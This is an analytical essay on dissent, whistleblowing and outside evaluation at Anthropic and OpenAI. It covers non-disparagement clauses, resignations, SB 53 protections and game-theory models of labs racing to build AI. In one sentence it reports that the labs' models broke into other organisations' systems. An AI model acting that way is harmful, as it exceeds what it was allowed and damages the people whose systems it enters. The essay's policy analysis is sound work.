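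*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, and some of its money has come indirectly from a foundation whose main funders hold Anthropic shares. Its staff have close friends at AI companies and share a building with some lab employees. Anthropic can also dismiss METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because they work for the government.

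The point about staffing may become less important, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The social ties are harder to fix. Evaluators who come from the same community as the staff may earn their trust more easily, but they may also share their blind spots, like March's recruits who already resembled the organisation they joined. METR has repeatedly published criticism that a merely friendly inspector would have softened. But it has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, which could mean that the risk was low or that both groups reason alike.

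Outsiders could settle that only by examining the evidence themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the lab and the evaluator. She adds that labs learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private. She considers current documents too vague to copy from. A lab that hides too much therefore weakens a strategy like Anthropic's race to the top.

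Publication is also the only power these evaluators are known to have. METR can report that a safeguard is inadequate, but unlike the US Navy's independent safety officials, it has no authority to refuse approval, so somebody inside Anthropic still has to decide to stop.

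## What happened to dissenters at OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI researcher who thinks her lab should stop can argue inside the company, speak in public or leave. The lab may punish her, for example by dismissing her or threatening her shares. It may also let her speak, perhaps even agree with her, and then carry on as before. Or she may censor herself because she fears reprisal or no longer trusts her own doubts. Self-censorship is harder to detect than punishment, which tends to come out eventually because it leaves behind contracts and angry former employees. Self-censorship leaves almost no trace, so a lab where many people keep quiet looks much like one where everyone agrees.

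Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with financial loss if they criticised it. In September 2026, Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and their chief executive largely agreed with a colleague who had resigned over this risk.

### Three departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

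Leike wrote in a post that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with later resignations. Two weeks after the post, Leike joined Anthropic. He had evidently lost faith in OpenAI's leaders, but not in the idea of careful people building frontier AI.

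Lichtenberg links Sutskever's exit to disputes over safety, but in his farewell message Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI's leaders would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. The next month he co-founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence. Half a year before that message, he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a secret memo to directors. He may have changed his mind or been polite, but the message is weak evidence of what he thought.

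Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, had left in April. He wrote that he no longer expected OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Unlike Leike, he did not move to another lab.

### The threat to vested shares

Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In two cases Piper examined, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to decide whether to sign.

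Kokotajlo was prepared to give up a stake worth roughly $1.7 million to stay free to speak. He said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, had signed, and later said he did so only to avoid losing his equity.

Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from the ban on criticizing it, unless it had promised not to criticize them in return.

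A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. It also made the silence of former OpenAI employees unreliable as evidence that they had left satisfied, because some were protecting their savings and outsiders had no way of knowing that.

Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He wrote that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing them since June, and that it would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. Nobody has reported that Anthropic tied these promises to vested shares. But it adopted the clauses despite its mission, and began to remove them only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal.

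### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They argued that as long as governments supervise AI labs loosely, staff are among the few people who can hold the labs to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws help little, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

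The signatories asked labs to accept four principles:

- no agreement that forbids criticism about risk, and no taking of vested equity as a reprisal for it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture in which staff may criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no reprisals against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

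The fourth principle conflicts with the case for secrecy. A sincere researcher who thinks she has been ignored could publish something that helps a careless rival, and Yudkowsky would count that as a failure of closure. The letter is meant to limit this danger by having her use an adequate anonymous channel first, if one exists.

All four of the serving OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 did so anonymously, as did two of the former ones. That suggests they were afraid, though it cannot show what OpenAI would have done to them. The mood had changed by July 2026, when, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing this letter was much less risky, because staff were joining their own bosses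 in asking a government to act, whereas the 2024 signatories had asked employers to give up a power over them.

### What the law now protects

California has since put parts of the first two principles into law through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. These companies may not use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They also may not retaliate against an employee for giving such a warning. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

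Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and pass reports to directors at least every quarter. Amodei counts Anthropic's support for SB 53 among its costly decisions. He said in a public reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, that Anthropic had played a "key role" in the law and had argued for a stronger version.

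SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or inside the company. These provisions don't protect a researcher who trains models and posts her fears on social media. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, but a lab can comply with the Act while racing its competitors.

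Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November. Federal law forbids public companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud. This law would protect an engineer who told the Securities and Exchange Commission that Anthropic had misled investors about whether a safeguard worked, as long as she had good reason to think so. It would not cover her if her only complaint was that the company's honestly stated strategy was too dangerous.

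### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry, and stresses that he did not call either lab's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure the labs were under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

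Most of Coxon's three years had been at OpenAI, where he still owned equity. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Kokotajlo had nearly lost something he had already earned because he wanted to speak, whereas Coxon lost shares he would have earned by staying, as anyone who quit that early would have. His sacrifice is a sign of sincerity, but outsiders can learn nothing from it about how Anthropic treats critics.

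He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. After four months there, he could describe how colleagues talked but had hardly had time to learn how the company made decisions.

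*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days. Leike's had drawn about 6 million. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", in a post that drew about 1 million views. Sharma also wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which criticizes Anthropic's conduct more directly than anything Coxon told Axios. Lichtenberg rightly warns that a message can spread because it is already spreading, so the larger audience for Coxon's posts does not make them more credible than Sharma's.

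### Agreement from inside the company

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that one was not clearly on track. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found such replies more shocking than the resignation.

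Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a longer answer that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior developers tend to be more concerned. He said they continue because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

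Anthropic published nothing about extinction from its staff poll. These posts partly make up for that, but they are the views of three safety researchers who chose to post. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. In a statement quoted by paddo, Anthropic said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

Anthropic deserves some credit for tolerating these posts. Few companies would let a senior employee say publicly that their industry might kill its customers, especially ten weeks before selling shares to the public. But the danger of AI is the least controversial of the four beliefs in Anthropic's mission. In a 2022 memo, Amodei told staff there was a 20 to 30% chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity", according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions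 Superintelligent AI* (2026). His estimate covers more outcomes than extinction and sets no deadline, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, Hubinger was expressing a fear that his chief executive had put in writing four years earlier. The journalist Kevin Roose, in a passage quoted by Willison, also found dread "a dominant theme" when he visited Anthropic in 2023.

An employee who argued that Anthropic's presence makes the danger worse would be departing much further from the mission. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of extinction at 11%, but one thinks it would be 13% if Anthropic closed and the other thinks it would be 9%. The first has a good reason to stay and the second has a good reason to quit, yet both would give the same answer if a reporter asked only how worried they were. Coxon rejected the reasoning that careful people must stay in the race, and Hubinger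 and Marks kept working.

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan came closer to a criticism of Anthropic, but it had no formal consequence. The company's current policy does not require its leaders to stop at any particular estimate by the head of alignment science. A researcher at Anthropic who sees a danger can speak publicly about it and keep working there, but cannot halt the work the way a deckhand on an aircraft carrier can suspend flying.

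### What Amodei did with the criticism

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, that the pace of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

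paddo compared the two men's proposals and found that they agreed only on the diagnosis. Coxon had suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also told CNN that Coxon's main concern was not with Anthropic in particular, and Coxon disavowed that reading almost immediately. This exchange appears in So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complains that the interviewer had asked whether Amodei believed AI could kill all humans and that he had changed the subject.

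It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic absorbed the criticism in September. Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its leader agreed with the general worry but played down the part about his own company. Five days after the resignation, paddo concluded that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", but Anthropic has since let outside evaluators in and delayed training its next model. It is hard to credit Coxon with either step, because more than a thousand lab employees had asked for a slower pace two months before he spoke. Still, the delay means that critics of the pace may have had some effect.

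Amodei treated an outside critic much the same way. In his October reply to Calvin, he wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". According to Mowshowitz, he accepted that Anthropic could have handled several matters better. But he conceded nothing about Anthropic's place at the frontier, which he called part of a "theory of change that we have held for many years", and he said he was proud of the record. He may well be right about the strategy. But if critics can win concessions only on how it is carried out, people inside the company will learn that objecting to the strategy itself is not worthwhile.

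### The doubts that Vendrov swallowed

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, when about 40 people worked in its San Francisco office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls that leaders were "very responsive to criticism" and that nobody threatened him, but he still kept his main doubts to himself.

By November 2022 he had noticed he was not very motivated. He had hoped to help decide how Anthropic could deploy AI for good, but found that colleagues had mostly settled the matter. The company would automate work such as customer support to earn revenue, which would help it raise money, train bigger models and do more research. He also could not see how its approach to alignment would work for much more capable systems. He swallowed his doubts, he writes, because his colleagues were brilliant and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too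 much.

In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He instinctively felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but "I can't win any of the arguments", so he decided he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. When he told his manager that he was not getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours so that he could do those as well as his other work.

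Vendrov put the burden of proof on himself, as NASA's managers had put it on their engineers. He was a junior employee arguing with people who had thought about AI for years, on questions that no experiment could settle, so losing the argument did not show whether he was right. Doubters will also lose arguments at an organisation that has better arguments than its critics, and a lab should not change course because a new recruit has a bad feeling.

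Staff also learned from their colleagues which motives were respectable. At lunch someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate of Vendrov's replied that some people just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on. When the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. His message supports the safety argument because it shows a leader discouraging greed through social approval rather than a rule.

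Vendrov warns readers that he wrote from memory, chose emotionally intense moments and held a junior role for a short time. He also left out whatever he thought would breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he blames a "fear-greed complex" for paralysing him at the company. He offered this interpretation three years later, after he had become a critic. His account of losing arguments is more useful, because people seldom invent stories in which their opponents were kind and persuasive.

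### From 40 people to a listed company

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, at least 125 times as many as when Vendrov joined and too many for Amodei to persuade individually. According to Washington Post reporting relayed by Slashdot, he leads through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly company-wide talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post found that several beliefs had come to seem obvious inside the company, including that AI will inevitably surpass people and that the United States must limit China's AI development. A former employee who left in 2026 described a pervasive idea that Anthropic should acquire more power because it would use power responsibly.

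The Post spoke to more than a dozen people, and the former employees among them asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation by Anthropic. Their fear is evidence of self-censorship, even if the company would never have retaliated. People with shares, confidentiality agreements and friends at the company have reasons to worry about speaking out even if no one threatens them.

A leader who ignores advice can also protect some kinds of dissent. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes a meeting at which a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI. Amodei refused on the grounds that AI raised more existential questions than earlier technologies had. One investor called him more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Another chief executive might have listened to the investors and told Hubinger to delete his post.

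Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and that its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, so a 0.001% stake was worth about $17.6 million. Once staff are free to sell, those with vested shares can afford to resign and speak out. But those still waiting for shares to vest have more to lose than Coxon's predecessors did, and every public criticism may now lower the value of their colleagues' savings. It is too early to know whether the listing will encourage or discourage dissent overall.

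Growth should make opinion inside Anthropic more varied. Newcomers drawn by the money may care less about restraint. But newcomers also kept March's simulated organisations learning, and an engineer who finds the founders' worldview strange may be the one to ask why being first is supposed to make anyone safer. The culture interview may screen out such engineers, however. The Post reports that Anthropic used it even for back-office roles, and that one hiring manager called it "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

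### People who stayed

Nearly everything known about dissent at these labs comes from people who left, and their accounts could be misleading because they are not typical employees. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 employees, 100 have serious doubts. In one year, 20 of the doubters (20%) and 45 of the others (5%) leave, so doubters make up 31% of the leavers. If a quarter of the departing doubters and one in 20 of the other leavers publish an account of their time there, about 69% of the published accounts will come from doubters, who were 10% of the staff.

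Staff who remain have biases too, because they own shares, chose to stay, and have to keep working with their colleagues. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, explained his decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but that he had shown the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He may have changed nothing, and many employers would expect to see such an essay first. A critic inside the company would still find it harder to write freely knowing that communications staff would read the draft. Marks gave the simplest reason for staying, that he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

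Retention figures avoid some of these problems because they count everyone. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025, from public career profiles, that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. These numbers are consistent with the idea that OpenAI lost people who disagreed with it and that Anthropic hired them. But Google DeepMind kept 78% without a uniform safety mission, so a company evidently does not need one to keep its staff. The figures also predate most of Anthropic's growth, and a rapidly rising share price gives people a reason to stay whatever they believe.

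Staff totals can hide the most important departures. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's group working on long-term AGI safety had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. He was not a neutral observer, but if he was roughly right, OpenAI lost almost half of the people best placed to object while its total workforce kept growing. Their departure also left the remaining staff more united. No comparable count exists for Anthropic, where Sharma, Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, the former team leader who wrote to his old colleagues, all left in 2026.

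A lab could measure self-censorship by surveying its staff. Anthropic already polls its employees about the future of AI. It could also ask whether they had withheld an objection to the company's direction in the past year, and why, and publish the answers.

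## When each lab believes it is the safer one

Zarkesh quit Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. He then had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, including employees of other labs, and his doubts grew. In the letter he published for his former colleagues on 26 November 2026, he describes how a sincere fear of AI can become a reason to race.

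### Why thinking well of rivals becomes uncomfortable

Zarkesh joined Anthropic because he believed it was more likely than its competitors to do good with powerful AI. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and the company once said that "you can't do safety from second place". A safety measure that might lose Anthropic its lead then has to do more good than the lead does, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification such measures seemed to need.

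This reasoning works only if the other labs are worse. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI. Individual employees have the same incentive. Someone who took the job to help humanity will find it painful to consider that her work may be doing harm. If rivals share her fears, she has less reason to think the world needs her lab in the lead.

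Other labs began to voice many of Anthropic's concerns. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it down. Zarkesh writes that such signs made it harder for him to dismiss the thought that his work had made the world worse, though they should have been welcome news to anyone who fears a catastrophe.

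A lab that has an incentive to distrust its rivals may still be right to distrust them. Several of Altman's former colleagues said under oath that he had misled people, and Anthropic's founders had worked for him. On 25 November Dario Amodei accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He could have made the accusation because of the bias Zarkesh describes or because it was true.

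Altruism can also strengthen the wish for commercial success. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay had pledged half of their shares to charity. The employee expected colleagues to give far more to similar causes, and so estimated having 99% as much altruistic incentive to want Anthropic to succeed even without owning shares. The employee doubted that the shares affected their decisions much and thought social surroundings distorted people's views far more. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

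### Two labs that both want to prevent a catastrophe

A simple example shows how two well-meaning labs can make each other more dangerous. Each lab cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. Each puts the chance of catastrophe at *p* if it leads and *p* + *d* if its rival leads, so *d* measures how much less it trusts the rival. Racing adds *r* to the risk, whoever wins. A lab that races alone is sure to lead. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of leading.

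With *p* = 10%, *d* = 10 percentage points and *r* = 3 points, each lab expects these risks:

| This lab | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Holds back | *p* + *d*/2 = 15% | *p* + *d* + *r* = 23% |
| Races | *p* + *r* = 13% | *p* + *d*/2 + *r* = 18% |

If the rival holds back, racing appears to lower the risk from 15% to 13%, and it looks better than holding back whenever *r* is less than half of *d*. If the rival races, racing too appears to lower the risk from 23% to 18%, and it looks better for any positive *d*. Both labs make the same calculation, so both race, and each expects an 18% risk instead of the 15% it would expect if both held back.

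This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for it whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the usual version, the players are selfish and would do better if they cared about each other. These two labs already want the same thing and disagree only about who should be in charge of it, so hiring more altruistic staff would not help them.

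At most one of the two labs can be right that the other is more dangerous. Even if one is right, it still faces an 18% risk. If they are equally careful, and the risk is 10% whoever leads, racing raises it to 13% with no benefit.

The labs can avoid racing without trusting each other completely. If *d* falls to 4 points, the risk is 12% when both hold back and 13% when a lab races alone, so neither lab wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. With these numbers, this is true whenever *d* is below 6 points, twice the 3 points that racing adds to the risk. A lab would still race against a rival that was racing, because the risk is 15% if it races and 17% if it holds back, so each lab needs evidence that the other is holding back. If *d* falls to zero, the risk is 10% when both hold back and 13% in every other case, so neither lab gains by racing.

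A shared mission can raise a lab's estimates of both *r* and *d*. Staff who take the dangers of haste more seriously will estimate a higher *r*, which favours restraint, while staff who think their own lab unusually trustworthy will estimate a higher *d*, which favours racing. In the example, a lab that raised its estimate of *r* from 3 to 6 points would be willing to hold back even if *d* stayed at 10. Knowing that a lab believes AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

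The example exaggerates how much a lab gains by racing alone. If racing raised its chance of leading only from 50% to 70%, a lab that distrusted its rival by 10 points would see racing as removing 2 points of risk and adding 3, so it would hold back as long as its rival did. The example also assumes that a second racer adds no further danger. If the second racer added another 3 points, the risk with both racing would be 21%, still lower than the 23% a lab expects if it holds back alone. Real labs also want money and prestige, which push them to race at any level of distrust. Nobody has published what staff at any lab think *d* and *r* are.

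### What more teams and more information do

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more general race, in which any number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

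In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than a win by an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is about *seε*/*μ*. But the cut also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway and that win is now more dangerous. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

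When two teams compete with *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of a half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is halved, both teams choose complete safety. If a third team then joins, with enmity still at half, safety falls to two-thirds and the chance of disaster rises to 33%.

Anthropic became roughly a third competitor, and distrust of the existing labs had earlier produced OpenAI. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams add danger. Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

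Their most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *μ* = 1:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team's lead over the second team limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is that lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 permits complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Frontier labs are closer to this case than to one in which capabilities are unknown, since anyone can compare their public models.

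This result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities. It gives labs no reason to hide how careful they are, so it is not an argument against outside evaluators who report on safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. They suggest lowering enmity through shared technology, common aims and mergers. Mergers would also reduce the number of teams. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it would have had a similar effect.

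Zarkesh describes a lab that thinks itself safer and so expects its rival to fail more often. This is not quite enmity, because a team in the enmity model dislikes a rival's success itself. In the two-lab example, each lab sees a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it leads and 80% if its rival does. It therefore values the rival's lead at eight-ninths of its own, which corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.11. The labs race anyway because a lab that races alone is certain to lead and adds 3 percentage points of risk. Mild distrust can therefore start a race if the labs think speed adds little risk.

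Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the effect on which Anthropic's defence depends. Their teams never become safer by copying one another.

### Amodei's defence

On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was not engaging with the heart of the criticism of its leaked AI bill. Amodei answered two days later in a post on X, which Constantin (2026) describes in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic raises the bar for the whole industry by "showing how it's possible to build the technology responsibly". In the full text, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei added that this is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, a lesson he said he had learned repeatedly.

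The reasoning is plausible. Competitors have little reason to study a lab whose models nobody buys, and they can dismiss its safeguards as something only a weaker company would accept. A successful lab shows that customers will tolerate safeguards. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a critic's reconstruction of the strategy, gives two more reasons to be at the frontier. Being there gets Anthropic into the discussions where governments decide AI policy, and it would give the company AI systems of roughly human ability early enough to help make more powerful ones safe.

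Calvin had listed nine things that he thought contradicted Anthropic's image:

- Four were about growth: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a figure showing that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.
- Two were about rules: dropping the promise to pause alone, and writing a separate compliance framework with nothing binding on the company's internal use of models.
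- Three were about public conduct: the letter to Congress about its models' hacking incidents, the comment about second place, and the draft bill.

Amodei said the four items about growth were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility and took responsibility for the three public missteps.

He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he thought improved safety at the company's expense. Most of them meant giving up money or customers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, turned away companies under Chinese control, put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, and published extensive reports on its models. It also kept biological safeguards so strict that, by Amodei's account, biologists joke about them and rivals use them in sales pitches.

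Three of the nine would restrict other labs as well. Amodei cited Anthropic's support for state laws such as California's SB 53, its support for export controls, and his June policy essay, where he argued for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities and a government power to block models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Backing such rules was politically risky for Anthropic. But a lab that wants to stay ahead can easily support them, because its competitors would have to follow them too, and export controls mainly hold back Chinese developers.

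The ninth decision, to delay the sale of Mythos, is the best evidence against Zarkesh. Amodei revealed that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February, two months before it announced one, and did not sell them generally until June. He wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that believed its lead protected everyone should have found it hard to give up that lead. However, Anthropic could use the models in its own research throughout the delay, so it gave up more of its lead in the market than of its lead in building the next model.

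Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had made large sacrifices in these decisions and that they were not cynical schemes, though he thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions. Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but it does not show that other labs became safer as a result, which a race to the top requires.

### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

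Three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that also tied safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulatory pressure on all the labs could have produced similar policies. The British government had asked companies to describe their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. METR was also promoting the idea. Anthropic helped to make such policies respectable, but nobody can say how much later they would have spread without it.

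Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, that the company had wanted its first policy to lead to "some kind of international treaty or legislation", which had not happened. SB 53, a state law, partly achieves this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. Altman and Amodei promised them access in the same month, although OpenAI's pilot was much narrower. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but both companies were also under pressure after their models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

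Labs can also follow one another towards looser rules. In October 2024, Anthropic widened its exception for rivals' behaviour. Six months later, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI might have done this anyway, but if Anthropic's example is strong enough to raise other labs' standards, it can presumably lower them too.

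Zarkesh thinks distrust also makes Anthropic's example less persuasive. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises his view that demonstrating good standards may have little effect on rivals without trust and communication between labs. OpenAI's managers will not readily adopt a practice from people who regularly imply that OpenAI cannot be trusted with AGI. Anthropic's staff want to lead because they believe their lab is safer, but that belief may reduce the influence they expected to gain by leading.

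### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith accepts most of what critics say about the danger and still chose to work at Anthropic. He puts the probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He does not think better medicine or faster economic growth currently justifies building superintelligence, so the only viable justification he sees is that somebody else will build it anyway.

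He nevertheless expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders cannot. It can study the most capable models and share what it learns, show the public when models behave in frightening ways, set an example for the industry, argue for regulation or a pause, and raise the alarm at the right time. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He says that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise do, and that he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

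Carlsmith is wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic acting well when this would seriously damage its business. He can imagine a time when the company should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Before joining, he had heard complaints that staff were too sure the company would put safety first, and he planned to judge for himself.

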